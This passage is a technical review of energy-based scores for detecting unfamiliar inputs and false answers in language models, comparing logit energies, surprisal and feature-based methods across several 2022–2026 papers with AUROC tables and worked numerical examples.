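| Prompt | 70.29% | 63.11% | 71.5% |
| Responses | 65.69% | 72.84% | 71.46% |
| Both | 64.44% | 77.12% | 60.21% |

Energy is better than chance in every case, so the level of the rewards carries some information even though preference training does not constrain it. Detection is weak, but it is best where the model's accuracy falls most. It also improved when LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced more words, and energy did better than MSP in that test. One likely reason is that damaging both responses lowers both rewards, and MSP depends only on the difference between them.

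It is unclear whether energy detected unfamiliar text or bad summaries. A French summary of an English post is arguably worse than an English one, and random words certainly make a summary worse. But AUROC was highest when both the post and the summary were translated, which removes the language mismatch. This suggests that the reward model also responds to the language itself. Comparing the energies of good and bad English summaries would help separate the two effects, but LeVine and colleagues do not report that comparison.

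## Energy from a language model's next-token logits

A generative language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits give one energy. A 50-token passage therefore has 50 energies, which a detector has to combine into one score. Sentence classifiers and reward models don't have this problem because they compute only one set of logits for each input.

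### Three quantities called energy

Let $z_t(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ at step $t$, $V$ the vocabulary, and $y_t$ the token that appears in the text. Papers on language models use "energy" for three different quantities.

The vocabulary energy is the single-label formula applied to one step:

$$F_t=-\log\sum_{v\in V}e^{z_t(v)}$$

The chosen-token energy uses only one logit:

$$E_t=-z_t(y_t)$$

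The surprisal is minus the log of the chosen token's probability:

$$S_t=-\log p(y_t\mid \text{prompt},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Taking the log of the softmax formula gives a simple relation between them:

$$S_t=E_t-F_t$$

*ZeroPoint* (2026) gives the same relation for energy-based models in general, where the training loss is the energy of the correct answer minus the free energy of the input.

Suppose a model has only three possible tokens and picks the first one at two different steps.

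| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (12, 10, 8) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Probability of the chosen token | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Vocabulary energy | −12.14 | −4.14 |
| Chosen-token energy | −12.00 | −4.00 |
| Surprisal | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The model makes the same prediction at both steps, but the vocabulary energy and the chosen-token energy each differ by 8 from one step to the other. Next-token training minimises the surprisal, so it constrains the difference between the two energies but not their common level, as in any softmax classifier. A detector relies on that level if it uses either energy alone, but not if it uses surprisal, even if its designers call the surprisal an energy.

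### Average energy of a generated summary

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested the vocabulary energy on a model that summarises news. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder transformer, on BBC articles with short summaries and treated documents from other sources as OOD. CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom also contain news, so they count as near-OOD. Reddit stories and two sets of casual dialogues, ForumSum and SAMSum, count as far-OOD.

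Their energy score is the average over the $T$ tokens of the summary that the model writes, at temperature 1:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t$$

A three-token output with energies of −14, −12 and −4 would score −10.

Ren and colleagues' scores use internal features instead of next-token logits. They average the decoder's final-layer vectors over the output tokens, then fit one Gaussian distribution to the averaged vectors of BBC reference summaries and another to those of summaries that the model writes for general web text. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the BBC Gaussian minus the distance to the web Gaussian. An output with distances of 300 and 320 scores −20 and looks familiar, while one with distances of 400 and 390 scores 10 and looks novel. Their other score, binary logits, comes from a logistic regression trained to distinguish the two sets of vectors.

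The table gives AUROC with OOD documents as the positives. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so the two rank outputs in the same order.

| Score from the output | CNN/DailyMail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit (far) | ForumSum (far) | SAMSum (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MSP | 34.3% | 61.6% | 87.7% | 71.5% | 82.6% |
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
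| Average energy | 46.0% | 59.2% | 96.0% | 89.9% | 98.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Binary logits | 98.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

On far-OOD documents, energy beats perplexity by 5 to 13 points and comes within 10 points of the best scores. On near-OOD news, energy is nearly useless. Relative Mahalanobis distance scores 50 points higher than energy on CNN/DailyMail and 37 points higher on Newsroom, and binary logits score slightly higher still.

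Both of these scores use web text for comparison, while energy uses no comparison text. This explains little of the gap, because the plain Mahalanobis score uses no web text and still exceeds 93% on both news sets. The decoder's features therefore contain evidence of novelty that the average energy loses.

Energy ranks CNN articles as slightly more familiar than BBC ones. One cause may be a common failure that Ren and colleagues describe, in which the model summarises a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". Once a model has begun a stock sentence, the remaining tokens are easy to predict and may well have low energy. The score covers only what the model writes, so an unfamiliar article can score as familiar if its summary is confident but irrelevant.

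For English-to-French translation, Ren and colleagues compared their scores with perplexity rather than vocabulary energy. Perplexity had an AUROC of 34.3% on IT texts and 35.9% on film subtitles, so it usually ranked these texts as more familiar than the held-out training data. Relative Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the English input, had AUROCs of 95.9% and 96.9%. Nearly every method failed on legal texts, where perplexity had an AUROC of 39.2% and relative Mahalanobis distance 38.9%.

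### Unfamiliar prompts and false answers

A model can give a false answer to a familiar question, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. It can also answer correctly when the prompt is unlike anything in its training data, such as one that defines a new notation and asks for a simple sum in it. In novelty detection, AUROC measures how well a score separates inputs from two sources, while in hallucination detection it measures how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, often to questions from a single dataset. An AUROC of 80% in one task is therefore not equivalent to 80% in the other.

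A model can translate novel text well. The legal texts came from a different source than the training data, but their translations scored 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.674 for the model's own held-out data. A perfect novelty detector would therefore have rejected some of the model's best translations. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts share many words with the training data.

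The same happens with summaries. People rated summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles 0.624 out of 1, not far below the 0.698 for BBC articles. Relative Mahalanobis distance separates the two sources almost perfectly, so a detector based on it would reject many acceptable summaries.

Ren and colleagues also measured how well each score predicts the human ratings, using Kendall's rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. On BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for relative Mahalanobis distance. On four pooled datasets, it was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for the distance, and adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two scores raised it to 0.415. The distance mostly identifies sources that the model handles badly, while perplexity helps find the worse summaries among familiar articles. Perplexity barely predicts the ratings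 on unfamiliar text such as the SAMSum dialogues, where its correlation was 0.068.

Most later work on token energies uses them to detect false answers. A score that does this well may not detect unfamiliar prompts, and the summarisation results give some reason to doubt that it does.

### Semantic Energy

Semantic entropy is an established way to detect false answers. A program samples several answers to the same question from the model and groups those with the same meaning into clusters. It then calculates the entropy of the cluster probabilities, which is high if the answers often differ in meaning. If all the answers agree, they form one cluster and the entropy is zero, even if the shared answer is wrong.

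Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, keep the sampling and the clusters but replace the entropy with an energy:

1. Sample $n$ answers to a question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate the chosen-token energy at every step of each answer, and average it over the answer's tokens.
4. Add up these averages within each cluster and divide by $n$.
5. Give every answer the energy of its cluster, where a lower energy means a more reliable answer.

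For an answer in cluster $C$, the score is

$$U(C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}-z\big(y_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. Suppose a model gives the same answer five times to each of two questions, with an average chosen logit of 20 for one question and 14 for the other. Semantic entropy is zero for both, while the energies are −20 and −14, so the second answer looks less reliable.

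The theoretical argument is that softmax compares a token only with the others in the model's vocabulary, whereas the real world contains continuations that the model has never learned. Ma and colleagues imagine a larger sum $Z$ over all of these and multiply the model's probability by the share of $Z$ that the vocabulary covers:

$$\frac{e^{z_t(y_t)}}{\sum_{v\in V}e^{z_t(v)}}\times\frac{\sum_{v\in V}e^{z_t(v)}}{Z}=\frac{e^{z_t(y_t)}}{Z}$$

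They assume that $Z$ is the same at every step, so only the chosen logit varies. But $Z$ is unobservable, and next-token training never compares the model's logits with it. Under this assumption, the model in the three-token example would seem to cover about 1/3,000 as much of the possible continuations at step B as at step A, although its predictions at the two steps are identical.

The tests ran Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on factual questions from Chinese SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The table gives AUROC for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The last column is the share of correct answers among the questions where all samples agreed.

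| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, one cluster only | Correct, one cluster only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% | 75.1% |
| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% | 85.9% |

Agreement among a model's answers does not reliably show that they are correct, since 44% of Qwen's unanimous answers to the Chinese questions were wrong. Semantic Energy improves AUROC over semantic entropy by 3 to 6 points overall and by an average of 13 points on unanimous questions. However, semantic entropy is always zero on unanimous questions, so its AUROC there is exactly 50%, and any score with some relation to correctness would beat it. Semantic Energy is still weak on these questions, since a threshold that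 accepts 95% of the correct answers also accepts 80% to 88% of the wrong ones.

These tests include only one rival method, semantic entropy, so the main claim remains unproven. An answer's average surprisal also varies between unanimous questions, and it needs no assumption about the level of the logits. If average surprisal did as well as the chosen-token energy on the same answers, the gain would come from using token-level confidence, not from information that softmax removes.

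Because energy is summed over a cluster, adding a constant to every logit changes how much agreement between answers counts, even though it has no effect on the text. Suppose five identical answers have an average logit of 10, giving an energy of −10. For another question, three of five answers agree, with an average logit of 20, and their cluster has an energy of −12. The split answer has the lower energy, so it looks more reliable. If every logit in the model were 10 higher, all probabilities would stay the same, but the energies would be −20 and −18, and the unanimous answer would look more reliable.

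Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies, because cross-entropy is invariant to their "scale". They presumably mean a shift, where the same constant is added to every logit. The loss does depend on scale, since doubling the logits (4, 2, 0) raises the top probability from 86.7% to 98.2%. Ma and colleagues suggest that logits behave like energies only because of the network's initialisation and the regularisation during training.

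### HalluField

*HalluField* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) defines the "free energy" of an answer as its total surprisal, $\sum_t S_t$. Unlike the log-sum-exp usually called free energy, this quantity doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit.

The method compares an answer with the model's other answers to the same question at higher temperatures. Vu and colleagues expect a correct answer to have low surprisal that rises sharply with temperature, and a false one to have high surprisal that changes little. For example, if an answer has a total surprisal of 1 and the answers at a higher temperature average 9, the rise is 8. If those values were 8 and 10, the rise would be only 2, which is more typical of a false answer. The full score combines two versions of this change with the change in next-token entropy, and adds them up over several temperatures with weights chosen by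 hand.

The surprisals are added instead of averaged, so length affects the result. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a total surprisal of 1.05, and a hundred such tokens have 10.5. If the model writes longer answers at higher temperatures, part of the measured change is due to the added length.

Vu and colleagues tested nine models on four sets of questions. In the printed results, HalluField has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 14 of the 36 cases, an equal one in 4 and a lower one in 18. A version that also includes semantic entropy has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in 27 cases, an equal one in 6 and a lower one in 3. The two signals are evidently complementary. HalluField alone is no more accurate than the older method, but it is much faster, taking about 0.0001 seconds per question compared with 41 seconds for semantic entropy, which needs another language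 model to group the answers. These times exclude generating the extra answers.

The formula for the combined version looks inconsistent with the explanation. It adds semantic entropy to the change in energy with a positive weight, but a large change is supposed to indicate a correct answer and high entropy a false one. If both hold, one of the two terms should have a negative sign.

### Vocabulary energy against surprisal on long answers

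The experiments in *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) come closest to showing whether the level of the logits helps. Their baselines include the average vocabulary energy, at a temperature of 0.7, and a perplexity score. The perplexity score is the average surprisal because the models always picked the most probable token.

GSM8K contains school maths problems, TheoremQA has science questions that involve theorems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and Belebele tests reading comprehension. Each cell gives two AUROCs for detecting false answers, the first using surprisal and the second using vocabulary energy.

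| Model | GSM8K | TheoremQA | MMLU | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.88% → 57.73% | 51.77% → 52.53% | 46.78% → 52.26% | 44.37% → 39.45% |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 53.93% → 69.97% | 59.33% → 77.86% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 69.33% → 73.69% | 68.77% → 67.30% | 53.64% → 56.37% | 46.07% → 46.81% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 64.25% → 64.35% | 55.31% → 49.41% | 88.39% → 91.67% | 92.37% → 94.34% |
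| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | 63.66% → 53.90% | 50.57% → 41.76% | – | – |

When four further tests on maths problems in French and Japanese are included, vocabulary energy does better than surprisal in 11 of 20 cases, with averages of 60.0% and 59.4%. Despite the close averages, energy scores 16 and 19 points higher than surprisal with Llama3.1-8B and 9 to 10 points lower with the distilled Qwen, where it ranks TheoremQA answers worse than chance. The level of the logits seems to carry information in some models, but a user can't know in advance whether including it will improve the results or make them worse.

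Averaging the energy over a long answer may explain some of the poor results. The models wrote out their reasoning before the final answer, and most of those tokens are routine. If one decisive number in a 100-token answer has an energy of −10 and every other token has −20, the average is −19.9, almost the same as the −20 for an answer with no weak point.

The method that Ding and colleagues propose measures how widely an answer's token vectors spread within each layer and how much the most important ones change between layers, without using the final logits. It has a higher AUROC than energy in 19 of the 20 cases. For the distilled Qwen on TheoremQA, its AUROC is 76.43%, compared with 41.76% for energy.

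### Spilled energy and entropy across layers

In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) avoid the dilution by first locating the tokens that contain the exact answer. They then apply two scores that need no training. Marginalized energy is computed from a single step, and spilled energy is a discrepancy between energies that should match in theory.

In a consistent energy model of whole texts, the chain rule of probability requires the weight of a passage to equal the total weight of all its one-token continuations. After step $t$, the logits give two energies for the passage, $E_t$ from the token just chosen and $F_{t+1}$ from the sum over possible next tokens. Ordinary training does not force these energies to be equal, so they can differ.

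Suppose the chosen token has a logit of 12 and the logits at the next step are (9, 8, 2). The energies are −12 and −9.31, a mismatch of 2.69. Adding 2.69 to every logit at the next step would remove the mismatch without changing any prediction. The difference improves on a single raw energy because it cancels any constant added to the logits at all steps, but it still depends on how the overall level of the logits varies from step to step.

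These mismatches also contain the same terms as surprisal in a different grouping. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t=-F_1+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(E_t-F_{t+1})+E_T$$

Surprisal is the difference between the two energies at the same step, so the arbitrary level cancels exactly. Any advantage of comparing energies from neighbouring steps must come from regularities in how trained networks set that level.

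Minut and colleagues report competitive detection on nine benchmarks with models including LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma, and say that the scores generalise across tasks. They also tested Qwen3 on synthetic algebra. According to their slides, the results hold for both pre-trained and instruction-tuned models, whereas confidence taken directly from the logits gets worse with instruction tuning. This again suggests that further training can change what the size of a logit means.

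Scores that ignore the overall level of the logits can also do very well. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) converts the intermediate results in every layer into next-token probabilities and records the entropy of each distribution. A small classifier trained on these entropies detected false answers with an AUROC of 81.0% to 94.3% across three models and four benchmarks, compared with 52.8% to 75.4% for perplexity. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from labelled examples of each benchmark, while perplexity used none. But entropy depends only on probabilities, so a detector evidently does not need the logits' overall level to find most false answers.

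### What the size of a logit depends on

The argument for using raw logits is that a model produces larger logits on subjects its training data covered well, and softmax discards this information. This could be true even though adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, because training could still produce a consistent overall logit level as a side effect.

Training could plausibly keep a language model's average logit near zero. As with two-class text classifiers, a gradient step on cross-entropy raises the correct token's logit by as much as it lowers all the others together. If each token has its own weight vector in the last layer, plain gradient descent leaves the average of those vectors at its starting value. That value is usually near zero, so the average logit stays near zero too. Real models use other optimisers, and some share these weights with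 the input layer, so this is at best an approximation.

If the average logit were exactly zero, however, the probabilities would determine all the logits. The only such logits that fit the earlier three-token example are (2, 0, −2). The vocabulary energy would be

$$F_t=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log p_t(v)$$

which is the average log probability over the whole vocabulary. Softmax would then discard nothing. The energy would mainly reflect how firmly the model rules out thousands of irrelevant tokens. This may be related to knowledge, but it is a less direct measure than the argument suggests.

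A large vocabulary can also distort the energy. Suppose the top token has a logit of 10 and 100,000 others have a logit of 0. The top token then has a probability of only 18%, and the energy is −11.7. If the top token has a logit of 11 and the others have −5, its probability is 99%, but the energy is −11.0. The confident step has the higher energy, so it is scored as more novel than the uncertain one. The negative energy can exceed the max logit by at most 2.3 with ten image classes, but by up to 11.5 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

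Vocabulary size also affects the energy, so a threshold for one model does not suit another. With every logit at zero, the energy is −10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and −11.8 for one of 128,000.

Energies are comparable only if the program saves the original logits or uses the same temperature throughout. Software often divides the logits by the sampling temperature before applying the softmax. If it records them after that division, a logit of 14 becomes 20 at a temperature of 0.7 and 10 at 1.4. The answers would then seem to differ greatly in reliability because of a setting the user chose.

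Some interfaces return only log probabilities. Treating these as logits gives a vocabulary energy of zero at every step, because the probabilities sum to one. If the interface returns only the five most probable tokens and they cover 98% of the probability, the result is 0.02, which measures how concentrated the prediction is and does not measure the level of the logits.

In this case, the chosen-token energy becomes surprisal, which is a reasonable score for a single answer but doesn't work with the cluster sum in Semantic Energy. Surprisals are positive, so each additional answer raises the cluster's energy. With an average surprisal of 0.2 per answer, a cluster of five identical answers scores 0.2 and a lone answer among five scores 0.04, so the method would rate the lone answer as more reliable. Averaging within each cluster would remove this error, but the score would then need to account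 separately for the number of answers that agree.
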